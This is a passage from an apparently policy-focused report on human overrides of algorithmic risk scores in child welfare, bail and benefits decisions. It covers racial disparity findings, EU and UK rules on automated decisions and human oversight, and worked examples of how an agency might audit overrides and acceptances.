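Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues (2022) reached a more favourable conclusion about overrides in *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions*. They analysed four years of decisions at Allegheny County's child protection hotline and interviewed the screeners. If the algorithm had decided alone, the share of Black children investigated would have been 20 percentage points higher than the share of white children. With screeners making the decisions, the gap was 9 points. In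 a later summary, the researchers used numbers from an extended analysis instead, so these figures are best treated as approximate.

Screeners said they looked at the whole situation and allowed for the tool's limitations. GroupLens' *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (2022) describes a worker who checked criminal and medical records only for signs that the parents abused drugs. The worker said that a prison term ten years ago "has nothing to do with what's going on today". If Black parents are more likely to have old criminal records, a screener who ignores those records will narrow the racial gap without thinking about race. According to the paper, workers reduced the disparity whether or not they intended to.

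Random overrides would also shrink the gap, so the smaller gap alone does not show that screeners corrected unfair scores. Suppose a tool would investigate 70 percent of Black children and 50 percent of white children, and workers reverse a random quarter of its decisions. They would investigate 0.75 × 70 + 0.25 × 30 = 60 percent of Black children and still 50 percent of white children, halving the gap from 20 points to 10. Reversing about 27.5 percent at random would reduce it to 9. The interviews suggest that screeners had reasons for their overrides, but random overrides could have produced the same totals.

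The figure for the algorithm alone also depends on an assumed cut-off, because Allegheny's tool recommended an investigation only for the highest scores.

*Heterogeneity in Algorithm-Assisted Decision-Making*, also from 2022, criticises earlier research for comparing total rates without accounting for differences between cases. At most scores, Allegheny's screeners investigated referrals about Black and white children at different rates. The study attributes these differences to other features of the cases and to the technical fault that distorted the scores. For example, if the fault hid more of Black families' history, Black families with a displayed score of 13 would have higher correct scores, on average, than white families with the same displayed score. Screeners who noticed the missing history would then investigate more of the Black families, even if they gave race no weight.

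This criticism also applies to Cheng and colleagues' comparison of total rates. But adjusting for case features can also hide unfairness. If teachers and doctors report Black families for less serious problems, or describe the same problem more harshly, adjusting for the allegation removes part of the disparity that an analyst may want to measure. An agency should therefore publish both the total gap and the gap among similar cases.

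### What happened to racial gaps after tools arrived

In a paper accepted in May 2026, Rittenhouse and her co-authors found that introducing Allegheny's tool reduced differences between Black and white children in both screening decisions and removals from home. Their analysis of wrong decisions in both directions suggests that children in both groups benefited. Together with Cheng and colleagues' results, this implies that screeners who had a score produced a smaller racial gap than screeners without one or the score alone.

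The randomised trial in Colorado had similar results. In that county, Black children were much more likely to face an investigation than other children with the same risk factors. *Better Together?* reports that access to the score reduced this disparity for low-scoring Black children, while also halving the gaps in later harm by race, ethnicity, gender and social class.

In *Algorithmic Risk Scoring and Welfare State Contact Among US Children*, Eiermann (2024) compared more than a million similar investigations before and after 121 counties in eight states introduced risk-scoring tools. Staff there use the tools once an investigation is open. The most common tool flags a child when the predicted chance of another confirmed case of maltreatment within a year is above 50 percent. Staff then usually review the evidence in more depth, and a supervisor checks the file.

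After counties adopted these tools, investigators confirmed maltreatment less often for Black and Hispanic children. Confirmations did not change significantly for white children and rose for high-risk and poor children. A tool can therefore reduce differences by race while increasing them by income. *Routinized Deference* found no such racial difference with screening tools, which staff use at an earlier stage.

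Eiermann's results varied between counties, and the study did not assess how accurate the scores were. It also did not show whether the decline for Black and Hispanic children came from staff following low scores or overriding high ones. Fewer confirmations could mean fewer false accusations or more missed abuse.

### Why the findings differ

The table shows how the gap between Black and white people under human decisions with a tool compares with two alternatives.

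| Place | Compared with the tool alone | Compared with people before the tool |
|---|---|---|
| Kentucky bail | Larger (9.3 points against 3.3) | Larger |
| Virginia sentencing | Possibly smaller, in a simulation | No clear change |
| Allegheny hotline | Smaller (about 9 points against 20) | Smaller |

The contrast arises partly because the two tools would have produced different gaps if workers had always followed them. Kentucky's tool recommended the same lenient decision for nine defendants in ten, so following it would have left only a small gap, and overrides could only make decisions harsher. Following Allegheny's tool would have produced a large gap, and screeners could depart from its scores in either direction.

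Random overrides would have narrowed the 3.3-point gap, so they can't explain the Kentucky result. Judges must have overridden recommendations for Black defendants more often, though possibly mainly because Black defendants more often came before judges who overrode more recommendations for everyone. The evidence from Kentucky that overrides can widen a gap is therefore stronger than the evidence from the Allegheny totals that screeners deliberately narrowed one.

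The decision-makers also differed. Kentucky's judges are elected and decide alone within minutes, while Allegheny's screeners hear a new allegation and work under a supervisor. No study has varied these conditions separately, so how much each one matters is unknown.

To settle the question, researchers would need full decision logs from several agencies, with each person's race added. If the logs also identified workers by code, researchers could tell whether individual workers treat groups differently or whether the groups' cases go to workers who override at different rates. Random assignment of cases would make the workers' caseloads comparable. Researchers would also need to link the logs to an outcome that doesn't depend on the decision, such as the hospital records in the Colorado trial. If agencies hid the score in a random share of cases, researchers could compare workers with the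 score, workers without it and the score alone on similar cases.

Invented case files that differ in only one fact can test unequal treatment more directly. Stevenson and Doleac describe an experiment of this kind with practising judges, in which providing a risk assessment widened the gap between the sentences of poorer and richer defendants. An agency could give its staff case files and scores that are identical except for the family's race, though staff who know they are being tested may be more careful than usual.

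## Designing oversight from override evidence

An agency that has studied its overrides can use the results to decide what staff see, when they may override the tool and who checks their decisions. Agencies in the European Union must also follow data protection rules on automated decisions and, from December 2027, the AI Act's duties for high-risk tools. Neither law binds the American agencies studied in much of the research.

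### What the law requires

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) limits fully automated decisions that have a legal or similarly significant effect on a person, such as refusing a social benefit. *Explaining automated decision-making* (Rijo, 2026) lists three exceptions: the decision is necessary for a contract, EU or national law authorises it, or the person has explicitly consented. A separate directive contains a similar rule for police and other criminal justice bodies.

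A decision can still fall under Article 22 even if a worker signs it. Guidelines that European data protection authorities adopted in 2017 require meaningful human involvement, and approving every score without looking at the case doesn't meet that requirement. In August 2026 the Dutch authority fined Uber €825 million for deactivating drivers' accounts without proper notice or adequate human review, according to Xinhua's *Uber fined 825 mln euros over automated driver deactivations* (2026). Uber said it would appeal.

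The EU's Court of Justice widened the rule on automated decisions in its SCHUFA judgment of December 2023, which concerned a German credit agency. The court held that a credit score can itself be an automated decision if the bank or landlord who receives it "draws strongly" on it. By the same reasoning, a firm that sells risk scores to a city's welfare office might be making automated decisions, even if caseworkers sign off on every case.

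The judgment gives agencies a reason to find out how much their staff rely on a score. An acceptance rate alone is not enough to measure this, so agencies also need assessments that staff recorded before seeing the score.

In February 2025 the same court ruled that organisations must explain the procedure and principles they actually applied in an automated decision. An organisation that claims a trade secret must take that claim to an authority or court instead of refusing to answer. A ministry that hid its scoring formula, as Poland's did, would probably find that secrecy harder to defend today.

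The United Kingdom has moved the other way. Since February 2026 it has allowed significant automated decisions if the organisation provides safeguards, except where they use sensitive data such as health records. Under the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025*, a decision is solely automated if it has "no meaningful human involvement". The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK regulator, opened a consultation on how to interpret the new rules with *Automated decision-making, including profiling* (2026). The ICO's draft impact assessment from May (ICO, 2026) mentions evidence that organisations implement meaningful involvement inconsistently. In November, the ICO still listed its guidance as forthcoming.

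### The AI Act and its new dates

Article 14 of the AI Act covers high-risk systems. These include many tools that public authorities use to decide on benefits, assess the risk of reoffending or handle migration cases. According to the European Commission's *Article 14*, which gives the text as amended in July 2026, the people who oversee such a system must be able to:

- understand what it can and can't do, and notice when it malfunctions
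- stay aware of automation bias
- interpret its output correctly
- disregard, override or reverse the output in any case
- stop the system.

The provider (the organisation that develops the system) must either build the necessary measures into it or identify measures for the deployer (the organisation that uses it) to implement.

*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed these duties to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, which include the public-sector tools above. A system already in use by then is covered only if its design changes significantly afterwards, but public authorities' systems must comply by 2 August 2030 even without such a change. An agency that introduces a tool in 2026 and doesn't significantly change its design could therefore wait until 2030 to comply.

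The technical standards were late, which was one reason for the delay. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, records that the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. By October 2026 they had published one standard, on quality management, and were still working on the others.

Compliance with Article 14 may be hard to check even with standards. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) argues that traditional compliance testing can't easily establish whether oversight is effective. An inspector can confirm that a screen has an override button, but needs evidence from real decisions to tell whether staff use it when they should.

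The duty to keep staff aware of automation bias is also a weak protection. *Automation bias in the AI Act* argues that the Act focuses on providers and doesn't adequately address the design and working conditions that cause the bias. Skitka's flight experiment supports this argument, since the students often followed a computer aid's wrong advice even though they knew it could err.

### What makes human involvement meaningful

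The most practical guidance comes from the Netherlands. In *Meaningful Human Intervention* (2025), a consultation draft from March, the Dutch Data Protection Authority asks organisations whether reviewers have information the algorithm lacks, enough time, and real freedom to reject its result. The authority stresses that the draft is not a checklist, since which questions matter depends on the context. It published the final version in July. According to Digital Policy Alert's *Dutch Data Protection Authority released whitepaper on meaningful human intervention* (2025), the authority tells organisations in that version to monitor override rates, among other measures.

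The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees the EU institutions' own use of personal data, sets a different standard. In *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), it calls oversight meaningful only if it improves the quality of the decisions. The two standards can conflict. A bail judge who listens carefully, has plenty of time and overrides the tool freely would satisfy most of the Dutch questions. But she would fail the EDPS's test if her overrides raised the rate of missed court dates and new arrests, as most judges' overrides did in the study by Angelova and colleagues. The EDPS states that it is not interpreting the law, so an agency should treat its standard as an aim, not a legal threshold.

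The EDPS advises agencies whose staff rely heavily on a tool's recommendations to treat the tool as if it decided alone. Its example is a system that police in Durham, England, introduced in 2017 to sort suspects by risk of reoffending. Officers frequently followed the recommendation, which the EDPS calls a classic case of automation bias. Frequent agreement alone doesn't show automation bias, because the officers may have agreed with the tool for good reasons. The advice is still a sensible precaution, since an agency that doesn't know why its staff agree with a tool can't count on them to catch its errors.

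### Green's case against relying on reviewers

Green (2022) argues in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* that lawmakers have put too much trust in human reviewers. Green examined 41 policy documents from around the world: 23 laws or bills, eight pieces of official guidance, and ten documents about two controversial kinds of tool (criminal justice risk assessments and Allegheny County's screening tool). The policies range from the GDPR's restriction on solely automated decisions to a Washington State law that requires "meaningful human review" of some uses of facial recognition.

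Green objects that human oversight policies assume people can correct an algorithm's mistakes, while most of the research suggests that they can't do so reliably. Green also argues that promising human review makes it easier for governments to adopt faulty or controversial tools, because the review appears to deal with the tools' problems. When something goes wrong, the vendor and the agency can blame the front-line worker.

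The results from bail courts and Swedish job centres support the first step. The randomised trial in Colorado fits it less well, because children had fewer hospital visits for injuries when teams could see a score and depart from it. But that trial tested the tool and the staff together, and didn't show that staff reliably caught the tool's errors.

The second step is harder to test, but US immigration detention provides an example. ICE defended its changes to the software by pointing out that officers had final authority, but officers in New York almost never used that authority to release anyone.

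Green doesn't propose to leave decisions to algorithms or to ban them. The alternative is institutional oversight, in which an agency has to justify a tool before using it:

1. The agency explains in writing why an algorithm is suitable for the decision. It also provides evidence that the tool improves human decisions and that the planned form of human oversight works.
2. It publishes the explanation, and can't use the tool until the public has had a chance to review it and a democratic process has approved it.

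Green's proposal would catch some bad tools before they affect anyone. But an agency can't know how its own staff will use a tool until they have used it, and evidence from elsewhere may not apply, so a small randomised pilot would help. Approval at the start also wouldn't cover later changes, which matter a great deal. ICE, for example, used 19 versions of its tool in about four years. An agency that adopts the proposal should therefore repeat the review when it changes the scoring, the cut-offs or the recommendations.

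Green also explains that governments give front-line workers discretion because public policies have vague and conflicting goals, rules can't anticipate every situation, and many people believe that officials should respond to a person's circumstances. But discretion allows prejudice and inconsistency, and no formula can determine how much discretion is right. In Virginia, for example, a rule against overrides would have ended judges' leniency towards young defendants without public debate.

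### Deciding whether to use the tool at all

Changing the screens and approvals around a tool won't fix it if it predicts badly or predicts the wrong thing. In the Swiss experiment, caseworkers' own estimates were more accurate than the algorithm's predictions. An agency can make a similar comparison cheaply by running the tool for a few months without showing anyone the results, asking staff for their own estimates, and later checking both against what happened.

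If the tool does better, the agency can show its score in a random half of cases and compare the decisions, as the Colorado county did. The main drawbacks are the delay and the need to link the cases to an outcome that doesn't depend on the decision. The Dutch Data Protection Authority also asks whether the decision itself is ethical, which a trial can't determine. Careful human review can hide the fact that a decision is unjust.

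The remaining choices have smaller drawbacks, which are easier to compare with an example. Suppose an agency makes 10,000 decisions a year, including 300 overrides, and a full-time employee works about 1,600 hours a year.

### What workers see, and when

A worker who sees the score first may interpret the file to fit it. The Dutch Data Protection Authority suggests having reviewers make some decisions before the algorithm gives its result, a technique called cognitive forcing. The agency using the algorithm can then compare the reviewers' decisions with the algorithm's results.

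Showing the score only after the worker has formed her own view protects her independence, but she may also become attached to that view, which could be why the score changed so few decisions in Douglas County. If the tool is often right when staff are wrong, showing the score late could waste much of its value. No study in these services has randomly varied when workers see the score, so it is unknown which timing leads to more accurate decisions.

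Recording a first judgment before staff see the score has a clearer benefit for measurement. If this takes three minutes per case, it would take the agency 500 hours a year for all cases, or 50 hours for a random tenth. That tenth, about 1,000 cases, would be enough to estimate how often staff change their minds after seeing the score and whether the change is usually an improvement.

The screen should also show workers what information the score leaves out. For a hotline, this could be a single line: "This score uses county records up to yesterday. It does not include today's call or criminal records." Such a line would have corrected the Douglas County caseworkers' mistake about criminal records. A worker who knows what is missing can also recognise what Meehl called a "broken leg", a decisive fact that the score doesn't take into account.

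A longer explanation may not help. In the experiment with Dutch police officers, explanations had no effect on trust, and the Dutch authority warns that too much data can overwhelm reviewers. It also advises against displays that prejudge the case, such as a fraud score in red. A bare score of 0.5 is little better, because reviewers can't interpret it without a comparison to other cases. The statement of omissions takes almost no effort to write, but someone has to update it with each new version of the tool. An outdated statement could be worse than none, because staff would trust it.

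The EDPS also recommends displaying the system's confidence in its result. That could help staff notice doubtful cases, but a tool that is missing part of a family's history may report high confidence in a wrong result, so staff should still read the file when confidence is high.

### Who may override, and who approves

The evidence for limiting overrides to senior staff is thin. In Allegheny County, senior screeners were no better than junior ones at investigating families whose displayed score was too low. The better bail judges were not clearly more experienced either. A limit would also stop junior screeners from overriding a score because of what they heard on the call. It seems better to let every trained worker propose an override and to log the proposal whatever the supervisor decides.

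Workers may be reluctant to override an algorithm even when the rules allow it. Staff in Polish job centres were allowed to correct a profile, but a trainer warned them that the ministry would check and that they would "have to explain themselves", according to research the Dutch authority quotes. The authority recommends that agencies review the quality of decisions without punishing individual mistakes. Agencies could also have a team share the decision, which spreads responsibility but takes more staff time. For example, if six workers discuss a report for 12 minutes, they use 72 minutes of staff time.

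If overrides need approval, the rule should normally apply to both raising and lowering the risk level, because requiring approval for only one pushes decisions towards the other. At ten minutes each, approving 300 overrides would take 50 hours. Approving all 10,000 decisions would take about 1,670 hours, roughly a full-time post, and the supervisor would soon be signing without reading.

An agency could save time by requiring approval only for large changes in risk level in either direction, such as from low to high. Large changes did the most damage in US federal probation, where overrides moved many low-risk people to the high level. For small changes, staff would only have to give a reason. A one-way rule like that of the Spanish police can be justified where one kind of mistake is much more serious than the other, as long as staff can still record disagreement in the other direction.

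### Reasons, time and feedback

A short list of reason codes can show which overrides rest on useful knowledge, as the Swedish caseworkers' reasons did. Useful codes would include:

- a fact that the tool doesn't have
- a written policy
- an error in the tool's data
- no service or staff available
- an aim other than reducing the predicted risk.

The last two options separate rationing and value judgments from disagreements about risk. A "something else" option with a text box prevents staff from forcing a reason into the wrong category, as federal probation officers did when they labelled policy overrides as discretionary.

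The software can also respond to the reason an officer gives for an override. If the officer cites a person's criminal record, it could point out that the score already includes the record and prompt the officer to explain what makes this one unusual. This might reduce double-counting, although nobody appears to have tested it in these services, and staff might learn to pick a reason that doesn't trigger the message. Requiring a reason for a random share of acceptances would make the burden more even, so that agreeing with the score isn't always quicker.

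Time per case is probably the most expensive item. Five more minutes for each of the 10,000 decisions would add up to 833 hours, about half a full-time post. The Dutch authority considers daily quotas a warning sign but says the right amount of time depends on the decision. It suggests watching staff work through test cases to see how long a proper review takes. If the agency can't afford extra time for every case, it can reserve it for the cases most likely to contain an error.

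Workers also need to learn how their decisions turned out, but feedback on single cases can mislead them, as a single arrest for a violent crime seems to have misled the weaker bail judges. A screener who hears only about the injured child whose report she closed will forget the families she was right to leave alone. It would be more useful to tell her, for example, that confirmed harm followed 3 of the 40 high-scoring reports she closed last year, compared with 30 of 400 among her colleagues. Her numbers are too small to show whether she does better or worse than they do, and the feedback should include that caveat.

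Measuring overrides requires linking records and waiting, sometimes for two years or more. Staff may also become more cautious when they know someone is measuring them. The Dutch authority warns that monitoring can discourage people from questioning an algorithm, so an agency should keep this feedback separate from pay and promotion.

Feedback should reach the developers too. If 50 workers report the same missing fact, the tool may need a new input. But the agency should check outcomes before it changes the scoring. ICE revised its scores to match what supervisors were already deciding, without evidence that the supervisors had been right.

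### Reviewing acceptances as well as overrides

Many agencies check overrides because they stand out in the log, but this misses most mistakes because staff usually accept the tool's recommendation. At the invented agency, staff accepted it in 9,700 of 10,000 decisions and overrode it in 300. Reviewers there now check a random sample of 200 files from each group.

The review has to be blind. Reviewers see the file as it stood on the day of the decision, without the score, the recommendation or the decision itself. Two reviewers independently decide what they would have done, and a third settles disagreements. A decision counts as wrong if it differs from theirs. The agency chose this standard, and reviewers can be mistaken, but the standard doesn't favour the tool or the worker.

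| | Decisions | Reviewed | Found wrong | Error rate | Implied wrong decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acceptances | 9,700 | 200 | 20 | 10% | 970 |
| Overrides | 300 | 200 | 60 | 30% | 90 |
| All | 10,000 | 400 | 80 | – | 1,060 |

An override is three times as likely to be wrong as an acceptance, but overrides account for only 90 of the 1,060 mistakes, or about 8 percent. If the agency reviewed only the 300 overrides, it would miss the other 92 percent. Because these figures are estimated from a sample, the number of wrong acceptances could plausibly be anywhere from 640 to 1,450, and wrong overrides from about 80 to 100. Even at the low end, there would be more than six times as many wrong acceptances as wrong overrides.

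If the only choices are to investigate or not, overrides reduce mistakes as long as fewer than half of them are wrong. It would therefore be a mistake for a manager to stop staff from overriding because 30 percent of their overrides were wrong. The 210 correct overrides each fixed an error by the tool, and the 90 wrong ones each replaced a correct recommendation. Without any overrides there would have been 970 + 210 = 1,180 wrong decisions, which is 120 more than there were.

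If two reviewers spend half an hour each on a file, the 400 files take 400 hours, plus some time to resolve disagreements. An agency with less money could review 100 from each group and accept a wider margin of error.

### Finding accepted cases that resemble overrides

At an error rate of 10 percent, reviewers have to read ten accepted files, on average, to find one mistake. A model that predicts overrides from case features can shorten the search. The analyst fits it to all 10,000 decisions and calculates how likely an override was in each accepted case. A high probability means that staff usually override similar cases but accepted the algorithm's risk level in this one.

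Some of those cases will have gone to workers who seldom override anything. The analyst should calculate the probability of an override by an average worker, by setting the worker effect in the model to zero. Otherwise the predicted probability would be low for workers who seldom override, and the search would miss the cases they accepted.

Suppose the analyst picks the 1,000 accepted cases with the highest probabilities, and a blind review of 100 of them finds 25 wrong. About 250 of the 1,000 are then wrong, compared with about 720 of the other 8,700 acceptances.

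| Accepted cases | Number | Wrong | Files read per mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most like overrides | 1,000 | 250 | 4 |
| All others | 8,700 | 720 | 12 |

Reading all 1,000 suspicious files would find about 250 mistakes, compared with about 100 in 1,000 accepted files chosen at random. An agency could also use the list before decisions take effect, by having the software prompt a second look when a worker accepts a level that colleagues usually override. If the agency doesn't have time to give every case a second look, it should prioritize these.

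The method assumes that staff tend to override the right cases, which is a serious weakness. Federal probation officers overrode the levels of most people with sex offences, and those overrides made the levels worse at predicting arrests. A model fitted to their decisions would send reviewers to the few people with sex offences whose levels officers had sensibly left unchanged. The comparison with the random sample guards against this. If the suspicious cases are wrong no more often than the random ones, the agency should drop the model.

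It also can't find mistakes that everyone makes. In the example, about three-quarters of the wrong acceptances don't resemble overrides, perhaps because neither the tool nor the staff had the relevant information, so the agency needs to keep reviewing a random sample of acceptances.

Agencies can also test reviewers with planted cases. The Dutch authority suggests introducing misleading data or results to see whether staff notice, and compares this to mystery shopping. If staff catch 12 of 40 wrong risk levels, the agency knows that they miss many errors, whatever the override rate. The cases should be fictional, because a false score on a real family's file could cause harm. Fictional files take time to write, and staff who recognise one will be more careful than usual, so the test may overstate how many errors they normally catch.

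### Warning signs in an override log

Each pattern in the table below can indicate a problem but also has an innocent explanation. The last column gives a check that helps tell the two apart.

| Warning sign | Innocent explanation | Next check |
|---|---|---|
| Almost no overrides | The tool is accurate and staff agree with it after reading the file | Blind review of random acceptances, planted cases and the edit history of answers |
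| All overrides go upward | The form forbids downward overrides, or most cases start at the lowest level | Read the rules, then calculate each rate only among cases that could move that way |
| One office is far from the rest | It handles different cases, follows a local policy, or has too few cases for a reliable rate | Compare cases with the same score and type, then exchange files between offices for blind review |
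| Reasons repeat what the tool already counts | The case is extreme in a way the score can't express, or the worker chose the nearest code | Read the free text and compare outcomes with accepted cases at the same score |
| The rate falls suddenly | A new version or rule brought the recommendations closer to staff decisions | Run the same old cases through both versions |

Small offices will often have unusual override rates by chance. If the true rate is 3 percent everywhere, an office with 100 cases will usually record 0 to 6 overrides, and one with 1,000 cases 20 to 40. A manager who questions every office with no overrides will therefore mostly be questioning small ones.

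### Why a target override rate would backfire

Setting a target for the override rate would change what staff do without making them better at spotting errors. An agency that monitors the rate may be tempted to set a minimum to show that human involvement is meaningful, or a maximum to enforce consistency.

Suppose the invented agency requires overrides in at least 5 percent of decisions. Staff must then make 500 overrides, but they saw a reason for only 300. If they pick the other 200 at random from the cases they had accepted, they will correct 20 mistakes and create 180, raising the total number of mistakes from 1,060 to 1,220. Even if they pick all 200 from the cases that most resemble overrides, they will correct about 50 mistakes and create 150. The European guidelines on Article 22 warn organisations against "fabricating human involvement", and overrides made to fill a quota would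 come close to that.

A maximum of 2 percent would force staff to give up 100 of their 300 overrides. If they gave up a random 100, they would lose 70 good overrides and avoid 30 bad ones, a net increase of 40 mistakes. Staff presumably could not pick out the bad overrides, or they would not have made them. Some would instead change the answers they enter in the tool, and the log would no longer show that they disagreed with it.

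The right override rate also differs between offices and over time. It should fall when developers add a fact to the algorithm that staff used to supply, and rise when a data fault makes the scores less accurate. A fixed target would prevent these changes in the rate, which are a useful signal that something has changed.

The agency could instead use blind review to estimate and report how many acceptances and how many overrides were wrong. Staff can't improve those figures just by overriding more or less often, because the reviewers choose files at random and don't know which ones contain an override.
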